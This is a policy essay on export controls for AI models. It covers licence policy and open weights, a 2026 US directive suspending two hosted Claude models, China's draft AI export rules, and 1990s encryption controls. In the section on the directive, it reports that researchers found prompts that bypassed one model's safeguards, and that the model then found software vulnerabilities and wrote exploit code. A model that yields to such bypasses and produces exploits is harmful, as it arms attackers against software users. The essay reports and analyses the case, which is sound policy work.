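An applicant facing a presumption of approval can train a model and plan a release date. Under a policy of denial, a developer whose business depends on open release would be foolish to pay for training. Most proposals for controlling open weights don't specify which review policy would apply, so it is hard for either side to say what effect the proposals would have. A bill that adds weights to the list of things BIS may control doesn't ban anything by itself, but it allows BIS to choose a policy that would.

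Speed matters because a model's value falls quickly. Mark and Scher argue that a flexible agency must be fast. What happens when officials don't reply may matter even more than the average wait. In 2000, an exporter could proceed if officials said nothing during the 30 days. Under an ordinary licence requirement, an exporter who hears nothing has to keep waiting, so an understaffed office could stop releases without refusing a licence.

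The criteria for granting a licence are the least developed part. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how developers should release advanced models openly. They propose tiers in which openness depends on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. These tiers could work as a basis for licensing, but someone would first have to decide what score on which test permits worldwide release. Developers would also need to see the criteria to design models that meet them. The US administration already reviews closed models, but Conner (2026) observes in *The Many Open Questions* that it has not made its framework public and that outsiders don't know which models it covers.

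Critics are therefore wrong that any licence requirement is a ban. There is a strong case, though, that a requirement with no way to authorise publication bans open release of every model it covers. Those who propose a licence should have to answer this objection, since they can remove it by writing a route to authorisation into the rule. China's export rules of October 2026 contain a registration route, which is at least an attempt to do this.

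### Who could comply

Large companies would handle a licence requirement best because they know how much computing power they used, already test their models, and employ export lawyers. Their main problems would be delay and the chance of a refusal.

Universities would have more trouble, because their research teams are international. If BIS took weights out of the published exclusion altogether, the protection for unpublished work sent to co-authors would presumably end too. A professor in Ohio might then need a licence to give an unfinished model to a Brazilian doctoral student in the same building, depending on whether weights count as object code. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* makes a related point about open-source frameworks, which are often maintained by contributors on several continents. It warns that sweeping or ambiguous controls could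 lead people to move their work to other jurisdictions and leave officials knowing less about where models go.

Hobbyists and others who modify existing models are the largest group and the least able to apply for a licence. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosted more than two million of them by 2025, and that its users increasingly make variants of existing models. A rule that covered one in a thousand of these models would require more than 2,000 licence applications, many from people who have never heard of BIS. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home may also not know how much computing power was used to train the original, and so can't tell whether the threshold applies. An exemption for small changes would help these people, but it would also cover anyone who removes a model's safeguards.

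Hosting sites would have to police what their users upload. The gun-file rules apply to reposts as well as originals, and BIS looks at what a file can produce, whatever its format. If a rule on weights worked the same way, a site would have to recognise a covered model even after users had renamed it, compressed it or merged it with another. A large platform could probably catch exact copies automatically, but altered copies would be much harder to detect. A site facing penalties would be safest removing any model it was unsure about, including some that needed no licence.

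### Where controls could still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, if they are applied at the right chokepoints. He dealt with export controls as a State Department lawyer, according to his Lawfare author profile, *Joe Khawam*. His general point is persuasive, because a licensing system needs someone who can refuse a particular buyer. Other writers' proposals suggest who could do that once the file is public.

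The nearest candidates are the hosting platforms and large American clouds that Mark MacCarthy's proposed ban relies on. In Tech Policy Press he compares such a ban to laws on guns and copyright, which are worth enforcing even though some people evade them. This is a fair answer to critics who treat any leak as proof of failure, though it is stronger for very large models, which most people can run only on rented machines, than for small ones. Gomes notes that free tools such as Ollama already let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company sees them.

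Chips are another candidate, and the one the United States already uses most. Gomes proposes going beyond sales controls by building checks into the hardware, so that chips could attest to what they were running and limit large jobs that had no attestation. Developers could then publish weights while someone still monitored the computing. He acknowledges that older chips without these features would remain in use, and that such monitoring raises civil liberties concerns. Both problems are serious, and the first means the scheme would do little for years.

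A third possibility is to control what a model produces. An essay on AI outputs in Just Security argues that existing law already does so. Under both the arms export rules and the EAR, information needed to make a controlled item is subject to control whether an engineer or a model wrote it. A company that uses an open model to draft plans for a controlled item and sends them abroad without a necessary licence has broken the law. This approach doesn't restrict publication, and it reaches people who mean to follow the rules, but it doesn't stop someone in Iran from running the model at home.

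*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to run its own technology without depending on foreigners. The answers depend on whom the ban binds. The government could fairly easily enforce a ban on uploads by American laboratories, since few companies can train the largest models. A ban on hosting is workable for the major American platforms. But to enforce a ban on possession or use, officials would have to find out what people run on their own machines, and nothing in the export control system equips them to do that.

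On sovereignty, Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI models generally need. Governments elsewhere can rent a foreign service or download weights and run a smaller model on the hardware they have. If American developers could no longer publish weights, those governments would have to rely more on hosted services or on open models from other countries, including China.

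## The June 2026 directive on two hosted Claude models

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier, and it switched both off for every customer the same day it received the letter. This was the first test of whether an AI developer could comply with a rule based on users' nationality.

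Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both closed, share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations doing defensive security work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

### The order and the reason for it

Lutnick demanded an "individually-validated license" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' copy of a Bloomberg report, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Bloomberg found nothing in the letter to show why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could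 deploy the models. The two accounts are compatible if Lutnick named a risk but gave no facts to support it.

Accounts of what led to the directive differ. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both this account and Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow trick that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

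Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is right, the marginal risk of the Amazon technique was close to zero. No order to an American company could have withdrawn the copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded.

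This answers only part of the government's concern. Anthropic tested what one bypass gave the user. A bypass that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would give much more, since by Anthropic's own account the underlying model is better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company also expects that someone will eventually find such a bypass. An official who saw the Amazon report as an early sign of worse bypasses to come would not have been reassured that the first one was harmless.

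Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, does such assessments, and that the letter did not need the review by other departments that licence applications get. But Anthropic says researchers at the centre tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the centre's assessment.

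The politics surrounding the directive make it weaker evidence that the models were dangerous. The administration and Anthropic were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary celebrated the directive, and that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted. They also asked whether Commerce had judged every model by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

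### Whether hosted access is an export

Commerce cited section 744.22(b), the rule on military-intelligence uses that allows "is informed" letters. It also cited a clause of the Export Control Reform Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that clause before.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis. But the first provision concerns particular countries, and the law firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. The House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging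 technology.

A more basic difficulty is that users of a hosted model don't receive the model itself. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls when no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreign remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that the House thought BIS lacked that authority.

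Commerce has two plausible replies. The first is that hosted access might amount to releasing the technology because it makes distillation possible. The Harvard Law Review essay rejects this argument. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison with distillation is a good one, though distillation on an industrial scale may be more practical than that kind of reverse engineering.

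The second reply is that an answer from the model might itself be controlled technology if it helps someone build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable for dangerous answers. But the argument fits the letter poorly, because the letter restricted the models as a whole and, as Mayer Brown points out, didn't identify any controlled item that they were necessary for. To justify blocking all foreign use on this ground, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters let such answers through, which was the point in dispute.

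Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls. This helps Commerce very little with a hosted model, because the weights stay on the company's servers and a control on them would apply only to the foreign employees who handle them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, distinguishes access to a capability from possession of a technology.

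An open-weight developer who received the same letter could not use Anthropic's best legal argument, because anyone who downloads the weights possesses the technology. The developer would have to rely on the exclusion for published technology, which may not cover a first upload.

On June 23, a customer asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The customer, Legion LegalTech, is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which gave Legion the access it had sued for. In his announcement, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a BIS evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by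 the models and conceded nothing about the law.

### Trusted partners, then everyone

Commerce first relaxed the directive for a list of approved users. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff, or to the organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions were approved. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

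So the version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if Commerce was judging the recipients more than the model. Semafor also reported that officials had worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. A list of approved users addresses that worry directly, but a developer who publishes a model's weights can't limit them to approved users.

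Commerce withdrew all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this an 18-day standoff, counting from the order to its withdrawal, though Fable users waited a day longer for access.

During those weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model produces. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised government testers computing power for their research and earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond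 existing tools, which amounts to marginal risk. Judging by Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon technique would have scored low on this criterion.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6, and that on June 26 the company released it to a short list of partners approved by the government. OpenAI described this as a short-term step, and no licence requirement was reported. In practice, the request may have differed little from a requirement, because OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its best products and had good reason to agree. Kessler made much the same point to the committee in July. Under an executive order of June 2, developers may voluntarily show models to the government up to 30 days before release, and he said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't.

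### GLM-5.2 and other reactions

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes GLM-5.2 as the market's response to the directive and says Z.ai released it openly the next day. On June 13, however, Z.ai offered the model only to subscribers to its paid coding plan, as a hosted product like the two Claude models. It released the weights on June 16, according to *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Interconnects) and *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026).

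The directive also cannot have caused Z.ai to build the model, since a system of that size cannot be trained overnight, but it may have influenced the launch date. Interconnects found the Saturday release odd and suspected Z.ai of exploiting resentment towards Anthropic, but it traced that resentment to hidden safeguards that affected AI researchers, not to the export order. Whatever the motive, the timing suited Z.ai, whose shares rose by as much as 48% on the Monday, as Chang reported in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*.

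GLM-5.2 was a partial substitute for Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reported that it narrowly beat Fable on one coding leaderboard based on human preferences and came second to it on another. On a test of long office projects, Fable scored 1,587, Opus 4.8 1,356 and GLM-5.2 1,266, but Fable cost about $31 a task and GLM-5.2 about $2.40. Tom's Hardware called GLM-5.2 the most capable model that many users outside the United States could legally access, which seems doubtful because Anthropic never withdrew Opus 4.8. Interconnects noted that nobody yet knew how GLM-5.2's cyber abilities compared with those of its predecessors, so its release isn't evidence that attackers shut out of Mythos had found a replacement.

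Other reactions are harder to attribute to the directive. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day after Z.ai's launch, and they say the timing was not a coincidence. The city had presumably done most of the work before June 12. They also mention Sakana, a Japanese laboratory that advertised a new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". This is better evidence of a reaction because the slogan refers to the directive almost by name, but Sakana is not a government and the slogan doesn't show that the weights were open. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates build on Qwen, but they don't show that the directive led to either choice.

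European officials and other allies complained to Semafor about depending on decisions in Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, recommend that such countries keep open-weight models as one of several hedges against losing access, but warn that this hedge is more politically exposed than people assume.

Within American laboratories, the order covered employees on temporary work visas but exempted citizens and permanent residents, wherever they were born. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore overstate its effect when they conclude that a ban on foreign nationals bars most engineers from using their own company's models. They rely on an estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, which includes people who were exempt. Rozenshtein worried that the order might still exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.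 Anthropic did produce a fix within the 18 days, though perhaps more slowly than it would have with everyone at work.

### What follows for open release

Anthropic had customer accounts, kept Fable users' data for 30 days and controlled every server the models ran on, but it still couldn't tell which users were foreign. Verifying that a business customer was American would not have been enough, because its staff could be foreign, as Legion's Canadian developers were. A public download page collects much less information about its visitors, so a nationality rule that stopped Fable would be even more certain to stop an open release.

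This argument has two limits. Reddie suggests that turning the models off for everyone may have served a political purpose. The order also took effect at once, and Mayer Brown reports that Anthropic found it infeasible to block only foreigners on short notice. With some months to prepare, a hosted service might manage it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* already advised companies to consider internal controls for checking users' nationality. But more notice would help an open-weight developer far less, because checking whoever downloads the file doesn't prevent re-sharing.

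The directive also worked, in the narrow sense that it ended access within hours. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, people would have been copying them for three days before the letter arrived. The remedy also depended on hosting, because Anthropic runs the new classifier and anyone running their own copy of a model could leave it out. Critics can fairly cite the episode as evidence that a nationality rule amounts to a ban on open release, while supporters of restriction can point out that the government could cut off access only because the models were closed.

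There seems to be no public evidence that the outage improved security. Kessler named no prevented attack in the testimony S&P Global reported, and Anthropic mentioned none in its two statements. The harm to defenders is easier to identify, though nobody appears to have measured it. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

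An effect would have been hard to detect in any case, because Fable had been public for only three days, which gave attackers little time to depend on it, and they kept access to every other model. The only documented improvement is the classifier. Government pressure probably sped it up, but Anthropic could have trained and deployed it without turning off any model.

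## China's October 2026 export rules for AI models

China appears to be the first country to handle the open release of AI models through export registration. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including the largest models, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Since that day, companies have had to register before exporting anything on the proposed list. Within a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that two leading laboratories, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and completed open releases.

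This is evidence against the claim that an export rule must end open release. But the draft would also ban some exports outright, and its wording may let officials apply the ban to strong general-purpose models.

### The talks before the draft

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a more closed Chinese industry since DeepSeek released an open reasoning model in January 2025, but that open releases have continued. Government support contributed substantially to the success of these models. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, had warned that this support was not guaranteed to continue.

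In June 2026, officials began closed-door talks about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks and the state planning agency took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. On July 8, Reuters reported that the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). On July 17, one day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems to keep AI secure.

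Officials had published nothing at that point. Apart from the reported meetings, there was one unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars. The ideas in circulation ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. By August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, thought Beijing was converging on three tiers: companies could release basic models freely, stronger ones would go through a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in domestic use.

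Cheung and Wang also explain why Beijing might not want to end open release entirely. Leading Chinese founders say a shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States. Open weights partly make up for the shortage, and they give Chinese chipmakers models to optimise for. Stopping open release would therefore harm China as well as the foreigners who use its models.

### What the draft would restrict and what it would ban

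The October draft would extend China's existing catalogue of controlled technologies. The first part of the catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export under any circumstances, and the second, much longer part lists technologies whose export is restricted. The draft would add 14 technologies to the first part and 26 to the second, across AI, biomedicine and solar power. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, other laws and regulations cover how officials decide which restricted exports to allow.

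For large models, the main entry is in the restricted part. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which translates and explains the draft's annex, gives three tests, any one of which is enough:

- at least 10^26 operations in training, the same figure as in the American Diffusion Rule;
- at least two trillion parameters;
- a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

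Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so under these rules Moonshot would have needed a licence to publish it in July, whatever its abilities. A successor of the same size would need one too.

The third test covers only models ranked in the top ten, so unlike a compute threshold, it won't cover more models every year. It can also cover small models if they perform well enough. It will be harder to apply than the other two, because a model that nobody outside the company has used has no public ranking. Evaluators would have had time to rank Kimi K3 in the eleven days between its launch and its open release, but a laboratory that released a model openly on the first day would have to guess whether it would rank in the top ten. A laboratory whose model ranked tenth could escape this test by waiting until a competitor released a better one.

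According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), the draft would restrict models of any size trained on what Chinese rules call "important data". It would also restrict advanced chip designs, the technology behind very large computing clusters, AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, and agents that can break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 at a time and use at least 200 tools.

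The entries in the prohibited part are mostly defined by a system's training data or purpose. They cover large models trained on China's "core data", which outranks "important data" in sensitivity; agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work; and technology for using AI to generate and vary malicious code. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) quotes a Chinese researcher who summarised the scheme as prohibiting "core large models" and restricting "important" ones. "Core" here seems to describe the training data. The most capable models are in the restricted part unless something other than their capability puts them in the prohibited part.

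The draft is milder than the July talks suggested. It keeps roughly three tiers, but the ministries haven't described a security review for the middle one, and the top one is defined mostly by criteria other than capability.

### Whether a first release is exempt

MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the text of the ministries' Announcement No. 48, excludes from its controls technology that has already entered the public domain through open source, academic papers or similar routes. This exclusion looks much like the American one for published material. However, because the technology must *already* be public, the Chinese exclusion covers Kimi K3, which anyone can download, but not a model that a laboratory is about to upload for the first time.

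The ministry's spokesperson made this clearer in answers to reporters the same day. The full text, reprinted in JRJ's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), lists open-sourcing an AI technology among the exports that would qualify for automatic licences or similar conveniences. An automatic licence would be unnecessary if the exclusion already covered first releases. Token Runner reads the two documents the same way. The spokesperson said the arrangement would "basically" let companies export as soon as they report, which leaves room for exceptions. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) describes automatic licensing as available to "eligible" AI exports.

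A foreigner can get the benefit of a Chinese model in several ways, and the draft treats them quite differently.

| How the model reaches foreign users | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Nothing |
| First open release of a restricted model | A licence, normally automatic |
| Hosted access to a restricted model, through an app, a website or other software | Nothing |
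| Lightweight version of a restricted model on the user's own device | Nothing |
| Restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | A licence, possibly automatic |
| Restricted model on a foreign customer's machines | Probably an ordinary licence |
| A prohibited model | Companies may not export it |

The spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Exempting hosted access is consistent with that test, since the weights can stay on a server in China. The US Commerce Department took the opposite view in its June directive to Anthropic. The exemption for lightweight versions fits the test less well, because those weights leave the country. Perhaps the ministry thinks a compressed model no longer contains the technology it wants to protect.

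Publishing a restricted model could also be easier than selling it. A Chinese laboratory would probably have to wait for an ordinary licence to install such a model for one hospital in Germany, but it could get an automatic licence to put the same file on a public site. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds, though the Diffusion Rule had the same oddity. It suggests that Beijing wants to protect open release for other reasons.

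The spokesperson did not say whether modified versions of exempt models are also exempt. For example, Kimi K3's original weights are exempt, but a student in Shanghai who fine-tunes them and posts the result is publishing a new 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

These licensing rules were not in force when the ministries published them, and the public could comment until November 15. Token Runner found no amended or final version on the ministry's pages on October 28, and there seems to be no public sign that the ministries had adopted one by early December.

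### Registration, and the two companies that reported it

The duty to register, which isn't a licence requirement, took effect on October 16 and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. The spokesperson said the purpose was to learn what companies want to export, improve management and guard against possible risks. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list, and must also register exports they have begun but not finished.

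Announcement No. 48 names three kinds of export that count:

- transferring ownership of a technology to someone abroad;
- licensing Chinese technology for use abroad;
- changing the technology's owner or controller to a foreign one.

The ministry can add others by notice. Open release isn't named, but it fits the second, because a licence such as MIT lets people in any country use the model.

The form is much less suited to open release. Companies use it to report the recipient, the destination country or region, the technology and its intended use, and the expected value of the export. They should in principle fill in a separate form for each recipient, unless they are sending several technologies to the same one. A laboratory that posts its weights publicly has no single recipient to name, and the announcement includes no instructions on what to write instead.

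On October 23, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed registration for the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. This is probably the best evidence that companies can complete registration for open models. It is the company's own account, but a listed company has good reason not to make a false statement to its exchange.

The evidence on DeepSeek is weaker. It comes from Yuyuan Tantian, the account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, which posted late on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment. In Stan's English version, the companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which makes registration sound like an approval. The Chinese wording in Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) is closer to saying that they registered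 and then completed the release and overseas licensing, which would mean that nobody granted them rights or approval.

Yicai also doesn't say what DeepSeek released. On October 20 the company had published its internal inference framework, the software it uses to run its models, so the report could be about that rather than new weights.

Both companies registered within a week, although it is unclear what DeepSeek registered. But two large laboratories in the first week are a small sample, and a favourable one, since Beijing was trying to reassure people that it hadn't turned against open models. A university group or a lone developer might find the process harder.

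### What Beijing says the rules are for

Beijing's stated security aim is mainly to prevent misuse. The spokesperson said that technology such as AI-driven generation of malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, or to get around national defences. If non-state groups or malicious actors obtained it, they might harm China's security and everyone else's. The rules are also meant to keep AI under human control.

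This is close to the best American argument for restricting open weights, which is also about small groups. But the draft applies it only to a limited extent. Finding vulnerabilities with AI is on the restricted list, and open release of a restricted technology would normally get an automatic licence. If the licence is automatic, the ministry would get only slight advance notice of a release, and a hacking group anywhere could still download a model that helps it find flaws in Chinese power stations. If officials intend to stop such a release, the licence isn't automatic in the cases that matter most for security.

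Some of the rules make more sense as protection for Chinese companies and their know-how. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that updating the catalogue can prevent others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies. The duty to register a change of ownership is much more relevant to foreigners buying Chinese AI firms than to malicious code. A trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) expects registration to affect cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary transfers of technology.

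Competition with the United States is presumably another motive. The spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as Beijing's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to that competition. The revision also has a diplomatic purpose, since members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted, would get extra help with the exports they need for shared projects.

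These aims conflict on open weights. Keeping the best models at home would help prevent misuse and protect know-how, but publishing them would help win foreign users and support Chinese chipmakers. In October the ministries seem to have favored publication for most models, but they could weigh the aims differently next year without changing the structure of the rules.

### Whether the rules amount to a ban

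The argument that a licence requirement is a ban depends on officials wanting to know who receives the export. China's ministries ask for this on their application form, yet MiniMax still got approval for an open release. Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's answers mention any duty to check who downloads a file or to stop people from passing it on. So a state can put open models under its export rules and still let companies publish them, at least if it is willing to give up control over who gets them.

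Registration, or a licence that officials grant to everyone automatically, won't keep capable models away from particular countries or groups. But the ministry now gets notice before the upload, and it could use that time to ask questions or to tell a company to stop. This has some value for open weights in particular, because nobody can undo a release.

Beijing could stop a release in several ways. The prohibited entry on malicious code is probably the most important for general-purpose models. A narrow reading would cover only tools built to produce malware. A broader one might cover any model that can write working exploits without help, as Zhipu's newest model reportedly can. The spokesperson did not say which reading the ministry intends. If it adopts the broader one, a strong model could move from an automatic licence to a complete ban without any change to the catalogue, and the ban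 would apply to the models foreign users most want.

The entry on core data gives officials another option. Most laboratories presumably train on public text and code and material they have bought or generated, and would say that none of it is core data. But an outsider can't easily check what went into a model, and a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may not want to argue. The ministries have promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops. They mention removing technologies that are no longer advanced, but they could also add new ones.

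CNAS's July essay argues that without reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, some judgements about which models to release may be wrong, and that an open model that passes a badly designed test spreads worldwide. The October draft doesn't solve this problem. Parameter counts and leaderboard positions are easy to check but are poor indicators of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or modify a virus. An official who relied on them would hold up some harmless models and might approve a small, specialised one that is harmful.

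Experts disagree about the draft, mostly about what will follow it. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics says that an export control is not an export ban in most cases. Ren Qing, a lawyer in Beijing, told China Daily that the additions are limited to core, foundational and advanced technologies and won't unduly disrupt cooperation with other countries. Vivek Chilukuri is more worried, and says in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft signals a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models. Catherine Thorbecke takes a middle position in her Straits Times column, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), arguing that Beijing isn't cutting off the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can.

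Thorbecke's reading seems the most accurate. As of October, the rules were not a ban on open release, and they were less of an obstacle than most American licensing proposals would be. But a laboratory that starts training a very strong open model today can't be sure it will be allowed to release the model. Foreign companies and research groups that depend on Chinese models don't face this risk with versions they have already downloaded, though their access to later versions depends on how a ministry interprets a catalogue it hasn't finished writing.

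## Cryptography export controls: the court rulings and the security record

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export encryption software, and treated posting it on the internet as an export. Those rules are the closest precedent for licensing open weights, because they too covered a file that anyone could copy once it was published. The government relaxed them in 2000, before any appeals court had made a final ruling on whether they were constitutional. Weak cryptography built to satisfy the 1990s rules was still exposing web servers to attack in 2016.

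### Munitions, short keys and PGP

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, but each extra bit in the key doubles the number to try.

The US government put encryption on the Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military equipment, in 1954. This caused little trouble while nearly all the customers were armies and governments. By the early 1990s, banks and software companies also wanted strong encryption, but the State Department still licensed it alongside tanks and body armour. Officials worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide messages that American agencies could otherwise read.

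In 1992 the National Security Agency agreed with software makers that companies could export certain products with 40-bit keys after a short review. Netscape later made two versions of its web browser, a US edition with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. A home computer in 2004, testing a million keys a second, could try all of the roughly one trillion 40-bit keys in under two weeks, but would have needed around 10^25 years to try every 128-bit key. The US edition was difficult enough to get that most Americans ended up with the international one, so the export rule also weakened security within the United States.

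The government had little control over software that was already online. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him, after people around the world had been using PGP for years.

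In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they promised to add key recovery, a way for someone other than the user to obtain the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a $250,000 machine that could break a 56-bit key. Commerce dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products the next year, and in January 2000 it lifted most of the remaining restrictions, including those on source code posted online.

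### What the courts decided about code

Three people who wanted to publish encryption code sued the government on free speech grounds. One question was whether source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. The other was whether an export licence is a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.

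In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Philip Karn, who had challenged the State Department's classification of a diskette as a munition. The diskette contained source code for several ciphers printed in the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, and the department had told Karn that the book itself was outside its rules. Judge Charles Richey held that the arms export statute barred courts from reviewing the classification. He also rejected Karn's free speech claim, finding that the rule was neutral about content and met the looser test for laws that burden speech only incidentally. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the rules had changed.

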